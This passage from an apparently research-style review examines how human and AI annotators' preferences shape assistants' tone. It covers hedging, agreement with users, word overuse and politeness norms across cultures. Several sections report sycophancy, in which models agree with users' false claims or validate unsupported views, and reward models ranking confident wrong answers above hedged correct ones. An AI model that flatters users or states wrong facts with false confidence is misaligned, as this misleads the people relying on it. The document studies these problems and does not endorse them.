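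The instructions encouraged hedging more explicitly. They told annotators to be suspicious of "strong factual claims and statistics" and to expect extra humility on important or sensitive questions. A later message to the regular workers suggested that they could "just view confident inaccuracy as harmful". This advice suited a 2022 model that often invented facts and web addresses. The same message also encouraged plainly contradicting a user whose question made no sense, such as one about putting machine screws in pasta.

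Anthropic dropped every comparison where the annotator marked the weakest level of preference, and weighted the rest equally. If an annotator cared only slightly about tone, pairs that differed only in tone would have been the most likely to be dropped.

OpenAI's published instructions for InstructGPT come from its final evaluations, and the training instructions changed over the project. In the evaluations, OpenAI wanted the assistant to use clear language, avoid rambling, and answer the question users "meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it", which penalises literal reading. However, OpenAI wanted a literal answer when a question rests on a falsehood. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the assistant should reject the premise rather than reply that "It's not totally clear". For close cases, annotators were told to consider which answer they would rather receive from "a customer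 assistant". That standard brings in the manners of customer service, however annotators talk to friends or colleagues.

An annotator who picks a friendly answer under instructions like these may be expressing a personal taste or following the company's. PRISM and Community Alignment give better evidence of annotators' own norms. PRISM's participants scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no definition of a good answer. Community Alignment instructed its annotators to "rely solely on your own opinion and personal preferences" and to disregard what the company might value. But 84 per cent of PRISM's participants had already used language models, directly or inside other products, so some may have learned how an assistant is supposed to sound from systems that earlier annotators had shaped.

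### What developers disclose

Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, examined how much of this information developers make public. The survey covers documents up to August 2025 for six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Chalkidis looked for answers to ten questions, one of them about how developers hired and prepared annotators, and graded each answer from 0 (no information) to 4 (a complete account).

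Detailed documentation exists only for early versions of GPT, Claude and Llama. Meta reported about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 but not the number of annotators or their demographics. It described tests of grammar, reading and writing style, though these may have applied only to people who wrote example answers. Google said it considers diversity of gender presentation, age and ethnicity for certain data projects but did not specify which. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic said it uses several data-work platforms and listed the types of task. Chalkidis found nothing on hiring for Gemma or Qwen.

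Chalkidis links the decline mainly to developers' shift to reasoning and agents, their having nothing new to report about human feedback, and the growing use of AI labels, but does not rule out commercial secrecy. The survey is reliable on what is missing but less so on some details. It places 53 per cent of InstructGPT's annotators in Southeast Asia, but that is the share of surveyed annotators who described their ethnicity as Southeast Asian. It later describes the early annotators as mostly US-based, which fits Anthropic's pool but not OpenAI's.

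The survey ends in 2025, so it doesn't show whether product documents have improved since. The February 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, provides a full record, with pay rates ($28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education), screening rules, exact instructions and demographic tables. But it covers a research dataset and does not identify the people who labelled answers for Meta's own assistants.

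### Experts, users and AI models as judges

Developers also hire specialists, such as doctors and programmers, to judge answers that laypeople cannot check. Doctors judge diagnoses better than laypeople do, but they also bring their profession's habits of wording them. Those habits enter the dataset along with the medical knowledge, unless the developer splits annotation as Coyne proposes, so that doctors judge accuracy and patients judge clarity.

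When ratings come from users, the annotators are whoever chooses to vote rather than a hired pool. Developers have long used votes from public forums. Chalkidis notes that Anthropic first trained its 2022 reward models on data from sites including Stack Exchange and Reddit, and that Meta used Stack Exchange data for Llama 2. Those voters follow the customs of their forum, and no demographic survey covers them. Ratings collected inside an assistant have the advantage of coming from people who actually need the answer. However, people who stop using the assistant because they find its manner tiresome also stop voting, so the ratings would tend to make that manner look more popular than it is.

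*Constitutional AI* (2022), an early Anthropic project with AI labels, used a language model's judgements to train an assistant for harmlessness, but that assistant had already been trained on human labels for helpfulness. Any preference for friendliness or humility in those human labels could have carried over. The balance has since shifted towards AI, and Chalkidis quotes Meta's statement that models generated most of the training data for Llama 3. Outsiders can rarely trace the norms back through the judging model, because Claude was the only one of the six model families in the survey with any published preference data, and that was the 2022 set.

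### Whether any pool included autistic people

The published accounts of these five datasets report no question about neurotype. The closest is a question about disability in Anthropic's survey, where one of the 115 occasional workers and none of the 28 regulars reported a "cognitive difficulty". That category is a poor substitute for neurotype, because it includes people with quite different conditions and many autistic people would not describe themselves that way.

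The records on language are a little better. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that annotators in the US, France, Italy and Brazil were native speakers of the language they worked in, and assigned those in India to Hindi or English by proficiency. Kirk and colleagues recorded how well PRISM's participants knew English, but state that they don't know which varieties of English are represented. OpenAI published nationalities, and Anthropic published nothing on language background. None of these datasets includes annotators' dialects, so nobody can use them to find out whether, for example, speakers of Indian English and American English differ over how much to soften criticism.

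Without a record of neurotype, probability gives a rough idea of who might have been there. Official estimates of autism's prevalence vary with age and method. The World Health Organization puts it at about 1 person in 127 worldwide, or 0.8 per cent. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has estimated 2.2 per cent for American adults and 1 in 31, or 3.2 per cent, for eight-year-olds in the areas it monitors. If p is the prevalence and a developer draws n annotators at random, the chance that none of them is autistic is

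$$(1-p)^n$$

| Prevalence | 28 annotators | 40 annotators | 115 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75% | 67% | 31% |
| 2% | 57% | 45% | 10% |
| 3% | 43% | 30% | 3% |

A pool of 40, the size of InstructGPT's, could easily have had no autistic members. At a prevalence of 2 per cent, PRISM would have had about 30 and Community Alignment about 72. But annotators are not recruited at random. Paid written work done at home may attract more autistic people than these estimates imply, while tests of agreement or conversational skill may exclude more of them.

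Including autistic annotators would not guarantee them much influence on the data. If 40 annotators split the work equally and chose the softened answer over the blunt one 70 per cent of the time, having one of them always choose the blunt answer would lower that figure only to about 68 per cent. An autistic annotator also might not prefer the blunt answer.

### From people to labels

A demographic table of annotators doesn't show how much of a reward model's training data each group supplied, because some annotators label far more than others. In Community Alignment, the median annotator completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249. A group that makes up a tenth of the annotators could therefore account for much more or much less than a tenth of the data.

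An annotator's background also doesn't reveal which norms they applied. A Filipino contractor who had passed OpenAI's agreement test and was judging answers as a customer might could have chosen what they would prefer at home, what they thought an American customer would prefer, or what they thought the researchers wanted. In each case, the table would show one Filipino annotator. The high share of Filipino and Bangladeshi annotators is therefore weak evidence that InstructGPT learned Filipino or Bangladeshi norms. The American majority in Anthropic's pool is likewise weak evidence that American norms were learned from it.

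To find out whose norms the labels reflect, researchers need to know who gave each one. Anthropic's survey of annotators was anonymous and its published comparisons do not identify them, so nobody can match survey responses to labels. PRISM and Community Alignment link each person's choices to a profile. In PRISM, however, people mostly wrote their own prompts, so differences in taste are mixed up with differences in what they asked about. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged, so researchers can compare how annotators from different backgrounds judged the same answers.

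## What preference datasets reward in hedging, affirmation and directness

A dataset of preference pairs is usually too large to read, and a reward model fitted to it gives scores without reasons. Researchers have often picked traits they suspected mattered, such as length or politeness, and checked whether the chosen answers had more of them. This misses any trait nobody thought to list. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that first finds the traits and then estimates how each one affects annotators' choices.

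### How the method finds traits

The method first turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. It then subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's to represent how the two differ.

People can't interpret these differences as raw numbers, so the researchers train a sparse autoencoder on them, a small neural network that learns to rebuild each list of numbers from a few recurring patterns called features. They allow 32 features per dataset, about four of which are active in a typical pair. A feature's sign indicates which of the two answers has more of the trait.

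GPT-5 then proposes a description of each feature, such as "uses emojis", based on five pairs in which the feature is strongly active. GPT-5-mini picks the answer that better fits the description in each of 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the description only if these choices correlate with the feature's values more than chance would explain.

So far the method has not used the labels. It has found what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the ways paired answers differ that annotators could have a preference about. It then uses the labels to find expressed preferences, the features that predict which answer the annotators chose.

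PRISM's answers came from 21 language models, which differed in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's came from one model that researchers had prompted to reflect diverse values, so they differ in what they recommend but are fairly uniform in style. Community Alignment's annotators are among the best documented of any dataset, but they had less opportunity than PRISM's to choose between tones.

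To find the expressed preferences, the researchers fit a logistic regression for each feature:

$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \sigma(a + bD + c\ell)$$

D is 1 if answer A has more of the trait and 0 if answer B does, and ℓ is the difference in word count. The fitted number a captures any general lean towards A, b captures the effect of the trait, and c captures the effect of length. The researchers define the change in win rate as the average change in A's predicted chance of winning when D goes from 0 to 1 and ℓ stays the same.

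If the order of the answers makes no difference, a change of −14 points means that the answer with the trait wins about 43 per cent of comparisons and the other answer 57 per cent. Preference training can enlarge this small lead. With β at 0.1 and both kinds of answer equally common at the start, the arithmetic used earlier implies that about 94 per cent of the trained model's answers would lack the trait.

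The features capture much, but not all, of what annotators respond to. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they predicted choices with an average score of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. They did worst on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data (HH-RLHF), where they achieved only 30 per cent of the reward model's improvement over guessing, so they miss most of what swayed those annotators.

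Some Community Alignment annotators wrote down why they chose an answer, which allows another check. About 60 per cent of 5,000 such explanations matched at least one of the four features active in the pair, compared with 33 per cent for four inactive features picked at random.

### What the labels reward

Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. Besides those already described, the datasets included Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers; a collection of Reddit comments ranked by upvotes; and PKU-SafeRLHF, which focuses on safety. The table gives their main results on conversational manner.

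| Dataset | Trait of the answer | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs where the trait occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Gives advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 | 24% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses affirmation or good wishes | 0 | 11% |
| Community Alignment | Frames things optimistically and omits critique | +12 | 10% |
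| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the user's preferences and circumstances | +1 | 12% |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 | 12% |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 | 12% |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses cautious, noncommittal framing, such as disclaimers | −21 | 22% |
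| PKU-SafeRLHF | Uses tentative language instead of assertive statements | +3 | 12% |

The large penalties are for answers that leave the question open. The effect is close to zero for answers that take a position but add conditions or tentative wording, as in the Community Alignment and PKU-SafeRLHF rows. The PKU-SafeRLHF figure may be noise, since only seven of that dataset's 16 features had a statistically significant effect. The HH-RLHF result is therefore good evidence that annotators disliked non-answers, but only weak evidence that they disliked tentative wording.

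PRISM's two figures on opinions are compatible, though they appear to conflict. The project encouraged participants to raise contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. Participants marked down answers that took a side and, more heavily, answers that would not engage. They preferred substantive replies that presented several viewpoints. This preference concerns how an assistant should handle controversy, and it is little evidence of how the same people would want to be told that their job letter isn't ready.

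The results on affirmation are mixed. In HH-RLHF, good wishes made no difference, and substantive advice beat brief, enthusiastic affirmation by 6 points. On Reddit, anecdotes and encouragement beat concrete guidance by 10 points. In Community Alignment, a focus on emotions and empathy lowered preference by 5 points. Several of these features contrast warmth with advice, so they can't show what annotators think of a reply that contains both, such as the soft answer about the letter.

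Optimistic framing is the clearest sign of a preference for positivity, but the feature's full description refers to leaving out social and systemic critique, such as comments on injustice, not criticism of the user's own work. Likewise, Community Alignment's annotators favoured direct answers by 36 points, but "direct" there means giving practical suggestions instead of turning the question into an ethical or philosophical one. Both replies about the letter would count as direct in that sense.

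Even a well-tested description of a feature can mislead. In PRISM, one feature described as a neutral, impersonal tone that avoids first-person opinions gained 5 points, while another described as avoiding personal opinions in a neutral, informational tone lost 8. In Chatbot Arena, leaving out pleasantries gained 5 points, but answering without commentary or small talk lost 6. The features in each pair must differ in ways their short descriptions don't capture. Movva and colleagues recommend starting with the descriptions and then reading the examples.

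Annotators may also penalise a trait because it is correlated with something else they dislike. Answers in Community Alignment that stressed environmental sustainability lost 34 points, although three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. In one example, a user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event and got a lecture on renting clothes. Examples like this suggest that annotators were probably rejecting irrelevance rather than environmentalism. Annotators could penalise cautious answers in the same way if those answers also tended to be less useful. A reward model can learn to penalise caution whether annotators disliked caution itself or just found the cautious answers less useful.

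### Where datasets reverse each other

Each dataset has its own set of features, so figures from different datasets are not directly comparable. Movva and colleagues therefore picked a dozen general features and had GPT-5-mini mark which answer showed more of each in 10,000 random pairs from every dataset. They then estimated the change in win rate as before.

Several preferences reversed between datasets. Reddit users favoured answers that took a critical stance and stressed harms and negative consequences, whereas Community Alignment's annotators marked them down. Chatbot Arena's voters strongly preferred an informal tone with jokes and exclamations, but PRISM's participants penalised informality more than any other trait. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Chatbot Arena, and less likely in HH-RLHF. When the datasets disagreed, Reddit and Chatbot Arena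 generally showed one preference, and HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment showed the opposite.

That division roughly separates people who vote on a public website from people whom researchers recruited for a study or a job. The two groups may hold different conversational norms, but they also saw different material. People wrote the Reddit comments, and their jokes may be better than those of the language models behind HH-RLHF. The questions differ too, and the same person might upvote a joke in their free time and reject one at work. Still, the reversals rule out any general claim that human feedback rewards formality, humour or gentleness. A developer who combines several datasets, as many do, may be combining conflicting labels, and the resulting tone may match none of the datasets.

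### The penalty on hedged facts

Earlier evidence on hedging came from questions with right answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested how a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant scored replies about capital cities, phrased in 30 common ways. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average. Replies that stressed certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain", scored 0.82, and hedged replies, such as "I'm not sure, maybe", scored −1.86.

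The researchers searched four datasets behind that reward model for the same kinds of phrase. Hedges appeared in 5.02 per cent of rejected texts and 4.47 per cent of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, annotators chose hedged texts 9 per cent less often than plain ones and 8 per cent less often than ones expressing certainty. Annotators did not favour expressions of certainty, which were also slightly more common in rejected texts. Zhou and colleagues therefore describe a bias against uncertainty rather than towards confidence.

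The reward model's penalty for hedging was much larger than the annotators'. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged replies implies that annotators would pick the plain one more than 99 per cent of the time. If "9 per cent less often" means a split of about 54.5 to 45.5, their actual choices imply a gap of roughly 0.2. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different texts, but it suggests that a reward model can turn a slight preference in its labels into a near-absolute one when it scores short factual replies unlike most of its training data.

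Training an assistant never to hedge could harm users, because people read the absence of a hedge as confidence and the assistant would sound sure of everything. In a related experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 participants in the United States hard questions about capital cities, each with the opening words of an AI's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look up the answer. Participants relied on plain statements nearly 90 per cent of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. When the reply opened with a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90 per cent of the time.

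Newer reward models also penalise hedging. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested the same OpenAssistant model and four recent ones, including the leader on a major benchmark. For the same question and answer, it compared "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...". All five models preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same answer with a hedge. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 per cent.

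It is reasonable to prefer a correct plain answer to a correct hedged one, since the hedge adds nothing if the model knows the answer. The mistake is to rank a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one.

Fein and colleagues also found that this bias is fairly easy to reduce. They located a direction in the reward models' internal activity that separates hedged from plain answers, and removed it without retraining. Afterwards, the models still scored plain answers higher on questions they got right, but scored hedged answers higher on questions they got wrong. Average accuracy on the benchmark did not change. Developers can therefore reduce a penalty on factual hedges that a reward model has learned from annotators.

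In the same tests, the older OpenAssistant model ranked long answers higher, but several newer models penalised them, apparently because their makers had overcorrected for a bias towards length. Some ranked a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. An assistant's brevity may therefore come from an engineer's adjustment rather than from annotators' preference for short answers.

### Agreement with the user

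Affirmation also includes agreeing with the user. Researchers have mostly studied this as sycophancy, which is agreement or flattery that the facts don't justify. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 traits, then used those traits to predict the annotators' choices with a logistic regression. Matching the user's beliefs, biases or preferences was consistently among the most predictive traits, though not always the strongest. But no single trait changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 per cent, and annotators also rewarded truthfulness.

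Agreement is often appropriate, for example when the job letter really is ready. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore separated answers that agree with valid claims from those that agree with invalid ones. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

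| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equal | Chosen answer less agreeable | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Part of the difference between datasets comes from the answers annotators were given. In Community Alignment, the two answers were so often equally agreeable that annotators could seldom choose between more and less agreement. When the answers did differ, its annotators still leaned less towards agreement, choosing the more agreeable answer about 52 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

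The margins in favour of the more agreeable answer were often largest where agreement was warranted. For valid factual claims, they were about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 4 in Community Alignment. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points and HH-RLHF's annotators by 3, while Community Alignment's annotators marked it down by 2. When users made unsupported claims about themselves, Community Alignment's annotators marked down agreement by nearly 8 points.

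Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that a general taste for flattery among annotators is too simple an explanation for sycophancy. They suggest the task itself may matter. Chatbot Arena's visitors vote for whatever they personally like, HH-RLHF's workers imagined themselves as the user, and Community Alignment's annotators worked in a study about values. They did not vary the task while keeping the people and answers constant, so this remains a hypothesis. They also audited the labels without training a model on them.

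If most of the claims in a dataset are valid, annotators will rightly favour agreement, and a reward model may learn to favour it in general, even when the user is wrong. When Fein and colleagues added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that reward models could answer correctly, the models favoured the user's answer between 24 and 63 per cent of the time. Removing a single internal direction from the models did not fix this, because it also reduced agreement with users who were right.

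*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that training on preference pairs passed on sycophantic agreement even though the chosen and rejected answers agreed with the user to about the same degree. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was chosen just 10.6 per cent of the time. Faint signals spread over many examples probably transmitted the sycophancy. An assistant may therefore learn sycophantic agreement even when an audit finds no preference for agreement in the labels. It is also unsafe to infer from an assistant's sycophancy that its labels favoured agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the earlier evidence linking preference data to sycophancy as mostly observational, without a clean separation of causes.

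### Whether AI judges penalise hedges too

Language models now write many labels, so how they judge hedged replies matters as much as how people do. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five models as judges. In one task, each judge had to decide whether a reply was correct, given the question and a reference answer. The researchers added strengtheners or hedges to the replies without changing their content. The table gives the share of correct replies, originally written by GPT-4, that each judge accepted.

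| Judge | Plain | With strengthener | With hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Most of the LLM judges rejected more correct replies when the replies contained hedges. GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more correct replies when they were hedged. But in a second task, where it chose between a correct and an incorrect reply, its accuracy fell from 92.9 to 86.3 per cent when only the correct one had a hedge. Hedges can also change which model a judge prefers. Llama-3-70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to GPT-3.5-turbo's 58.6 per cent of the time, but only 22.8 per cent of the time once hedges were added to GPT-4o's.

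Human graders were about equally accurate whatever the wording. Nine people, three for each wording, judged 100 replies, and their accuracy was 87.3 per cent for plain and strengthened replies and 87.0 per cent for hedged ones. The group was too small to rule out a difference of a few points. Still, the result suggests that how much people penalise hedging depends on what they are asked to judge. Zhou and colleagues studied choices between texts, whereas these graders only had to check a fact against a reference. A developer who wants to keep honest hedges could split annotation, as Coyne proposes, and collect judgements of correctness separately.

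These judges date from 2023 and 2024, but Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) applied Movva and colleagues' approach to newer ones in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*. They tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 27,734 pairs from Community Alignment, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. The models agreed with human annotators about 70 per cent of the time and with each other about 82 per cent. All three favoured answers that focused on concrete structures and measurable processes over answers that embraced flexibility and uncertainty, while people had a slight preference for the second kind. This difference concerns the advice more than its wording, so it's only indirect evidence about hedges.

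The models' preferences also differed from people's on warmth and formality. Both people and models preferred answers about emotions and empathy to answers about growth and resilience, but the models' preference was stronger by at least 7 points. On Reddit questions about academic life, people tended to prefer shorter, more informal comments, while GPT-5.1 tended to prefer longer, more formal ones. Across the academic and legal Reddit questions, GPT-5.1's choices matched the users' votes only about 30 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. Replacing human labels with AI labels can therefore change the tone a dataset rewards, and the change would be similar wherever developers used these judges.

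Written instructions can also encourage agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write marking criteria for 20 values they expected to encourage agreement, including supportiveness and empathy. The request did not mention sycophancy, but the criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views" and penalised challenges to the user. The researchers used a judge with these criteria to train a small Llama model, and compared it with models trained on criteria for the opposite values. After 1,000 training steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 per cent of test cases with the original criteria and 36.9 per cent with the opposite ones. With 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions. A company that asks an AI judge for a supportive assistant may therefore get a somewhat more agreeable one, even if no annotator preferred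 it.

### The missing test of polite hedges and indirectness

The studies of factual hedges all use phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure", in which a speaker admits to not knowing something, whereas the hedges in the soft reply about the letter are only polite. HH-RLHF's most relevant feature makes the problem worse because it groups honest admissions of uncertainty with deflection. None of these results shows how annotators respond to purely polite hedges.

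Measures of agreement also mix how much an answer disagrees with how bluntly it does so. On the seven-step scale that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used, a strong challenge scores 0 and a soft challenge scores 1, so a blunt answer and a gentle one receive different scores even if they disagree with the user equally. Some of the apparent preference for agreement could therefore be a preference for gentler disagreement, and the overall margins do not separate the two.

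Unusually, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory of face to measure indirect language separately from four other behaviours, including emotional validation and advice that avoids any real action. GPT-4o judged whether each answer contained indirect language, and agreed with human experts more than 83 per cent of the time. In 1,404 requests for personal advice taken from preference datasets, the preferred answers showed more emotional validation and indirect language than the rejected ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the differences in this research as significant but small.

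This is the best available evidence that annotators reward a soft manner, and it points the opposite way from the findings on factual hedges. Both can be true, since people may want an assistant to know the capital of Mauritania and also prefer that it suggest changes to their lives rather than order them. However, Cheng and colleagues group hedging, deference and suggestions in place of commands into one category, which includes answers with a plain meaning, such as "Here are some strategies that might help". Their result therefore cannot show whether annotators like having to infer a verdict, the feature of soft replies most likely to cause misunderstanding.

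A direct test would take one answer to the question about the letter and change one thing at a time, by adding praise, adding "might perhaps" or removing the word "no". Every version would give the same advice at roughly the same length. Fein and colleagues already use this design for factual hedges, and it would work equally well with annotators, reward models and AI judges.

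## Whether annotators' backgrounds explain the preferences

The best-known claim that annotators passed their own English on to an assistant concerns the word "delve". *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) reports that the frequency of "delves" in PubMed, a database of biomedical abstracts, rose from 0.21 per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024, as scientists began using ChatGPT for their writing. In abstracts written by ChatGPT for the study, "delves" appeared about 183 times per million words.

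One popular explanation for language models' frequent use of "delve" is that companies hired annotators in Africa. If the word is ordinary in Nigerian English, Nigerian annotators may have picked answers containing it because those answers sounded right to them, and preference training would then have taught models to use it with everyone. Juzek and Ward credit the idea to a 2024 column by the journalist Alex Hern.

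They checked this explanation against the International Corpus of English, a collection of texts from many countries. "Delve" and the other words that ChatGPT overuses were not especially common in any national variety. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the sample for most varieties is about a million words. "Delve" occurs once or twice per million words in Wikipedia and news text, so a variety that used it twice as often would be hard to spot in a sample that size.

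The little that OpenAI has published about its annotators does not suggest that they were mainly African either. The 19 people who answered its survey of InstructGPT's annotators were mostly Filipino, Bangladeshi or American, though different people may have worked on ChatGPT.

Juzek and Ward also asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the overused words. When one abstract had "delve" in its first sentence, participants chose the other about 58 per cent of the time. Their choices on the remaining pairs were split almost evenly. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated "delve" with AI. The researchers had also instructed ChatGPT to include the words, which may have made those abstracts worse.

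### A preference without a comparison group

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) reports a later, larger experiment. It began by comparing two versions of a small Llama model from Meta, a base version trained only to predict text and an Instruct version that Meta had trained further, partly on preference pairs. Both versions continued the same 9,853 abstracts from 2020. "Nuanced" was more than 80 times as common in the Instruct version's text as in the base version's, and "reliance" more than 30 times. Meta had also trained the Instruct version on written demonstrations and for safety, so this comparison alone doesn't show that preference pairs caused the difference.

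The researchers therefore tested whether people prefer such words. The Instruct model wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords. For 30 of the abstracts, the researchers paired a version containing many of the favoured words with one of similar length containing few. They excluded every version with "delve" or another well-known AI word because participants might recognise it, so the experiment cannot show whether people like those words.

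To imitate a commercial annotator pool, Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is official or widely used. Nine in ten were from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. After the researchers removed careless and implausibly fast participants, 4,039 ratings remained. Participants chose the version rich in favoured words over the other 52.4 per cent of the time.

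Even a preference this small could affect an assistant. It implies a reward gap of about 0.1. If β is 0.1 and both versions are equally likely before training, the trained model would write the word-rich version 72 per cent of the time, by the same calculation as earlier.

But the lean may be due to chance. The main statistical test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although they came from about 213 people and one person's choices tend to resemble one another. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between text pairs. They reported that its estimate, 0.524, is far above zero, but a person with no preference would score 0.5. Their figures imply a standard error of about 0.016, so the estimate is only 1.5 standard errors above 0.5, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in eight.

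The results for "nuanced" also fit the explanation poorly. Its use had grown more than that of any other word in the Instruct model, yet participants chose the word-rich version only 46.6 per cent of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5 per cent when it did not. Perhaps they had come to recognise this word as well.

Even if the preference is real, it is not evidence of a regional norm, because nobody outside the Global South judged the same pairs. Readers in the United States or Britain might also have chosen the version with more of the overused words 52 per cent of the time, in which case region would not explain the preference. Juzek and Ward acknowledge this, and list age, dialect and the task itself as other possible explanations. Their participants were 30 years old on average, and most of the overused words were already spreading before ChatGPT, so the preference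 might be generational.

The task could matter if people who skim unfamiliar text treat impressive words as a sign of quality. This experiment was poorly suited to detecting that because the researchers had removed the fastest readers. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need at least a second group of the same age from elsewhere to judge the same 30 pairs for the same pay.

### How groups differ in judging politeness

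*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) compared politeness ratings across demographic groups. Its dataset, POPQUORN, includes 25,042 politeness ratings from 506 people recruited to match the US population in sex, age and race. Each person read 50 work emails, imagined that a colleague had sent them, and rated each from 1 (not polite at all) to 5 (very polite). Some were original emails from the energy company Enron, and others were versions that a separate group of participants had rewritten to sound more polite.

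The researchers estimated how much ratings of the same email differed between groups. The table compares some of these gaps with the effect of the rewriting.

| Comparison | Difference in politeness rating (points) |
|---|---|
| Rewritten emails vs originals | +0.8 |
| Annotators aged 50–54 vs 18–25 | +0.31 |
| Black vs Asian annotators | +0.19 |
| White vs Asian annotators | +0.06 |
| Women vs men | −0.04 |
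| College degree vs high school only | −0.15 |

The largest gap between groups is less than half the effect of rewriting an email, and it may not reflect age itself. Annotators aged 25–29 gave ratings 0.29 points higher than the youngest annotators did, those aged 30–34 only 0.08 higher, and those aged 45–49 0.30 higher. A generational norm would probably change more smoothly with age. Each age group contained a few dozen people, so a handful of generous raters could produce these jumps.

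Pei and Jurgens's analysis accounted for some emails being more polite than others, but not for some annotators being more lenient than others. It therefore counted fifty ratings from one lenient person almost like ratings from fifty lenient people, which made chance gaps between groups look more reliable than they were. The published gaps are still the best estimates from these data, but their margins of error should be wider.

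The published results do not include the share of variation in ratings that background explains, but they allow a rough estimate. If ratings typically fall about one point from their average, the gaps for age, race, education and gender would together account for about 2 per cent of the variation. The annotators' agreement score was 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, so a much larger share, roughly half or more, came from people rating the same email differently. Some of that disagreement was whim or inattention, and the rest was lasting differences between individuals that these four attributes do not capture.

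Pei and Jurgens saw a clearer sign of bias in POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings of Reddit comments, but the number of annotators in each group could explain it. White annotators' average ratings correlated at 0.66 with an earlier dataset, against about 0.4 for Black and for Asian annotators. Pei and Jurgens suggest that the earlier dataset mainly reflects White people's views. But each comment had fewer than nine ratings, and in a sample matching the US population, perhaps six would come from White annotators and one from a Black annotator. An average of six ratings varies less than a single rating, so it would correlate better with any other dataset. Given how much the annotators agreed in these data, that alone would produce a gap of about this size.

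When asked to make the emails polite, the American writers added warmth much more than hedging. On average, they made the emails 26 per cent longer and added thanks and positive words. By an automatic measure, the emails became only 3 per cent less certain.

However, politeness ratings don't measure whether annotators prefer an answer. Two annotators may agree that a soft answer about a job letter is polite but disagree about whether they would want it.

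### Which style suits which culture

*Culturally-Aware Conversations* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2025) addresses preferred style more directly. It uses 48 short conversations, each with five possible replies that carry roughly the same message in different styles. Depending on the conversation, the replies range from direct to indirect, polite to rude, or proud to humble. The speakers also vary, from a boss and an employee to a grandparent and a child. Three people from each of eight countries picked the reply that best suited the culture they grew up in.

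Dutch annotators favoured directness and Japanese annotators favoured politeness, which fits familiar descriptions of both cultures. Indian annotators expected thanks at work but much less within the family. If preferences depend on relationships in this way more widely, nationality alone will not determine which tone an annotator wants from an assistant, because that will also depend on whether they think of it as a colleague, a servant or a friend.

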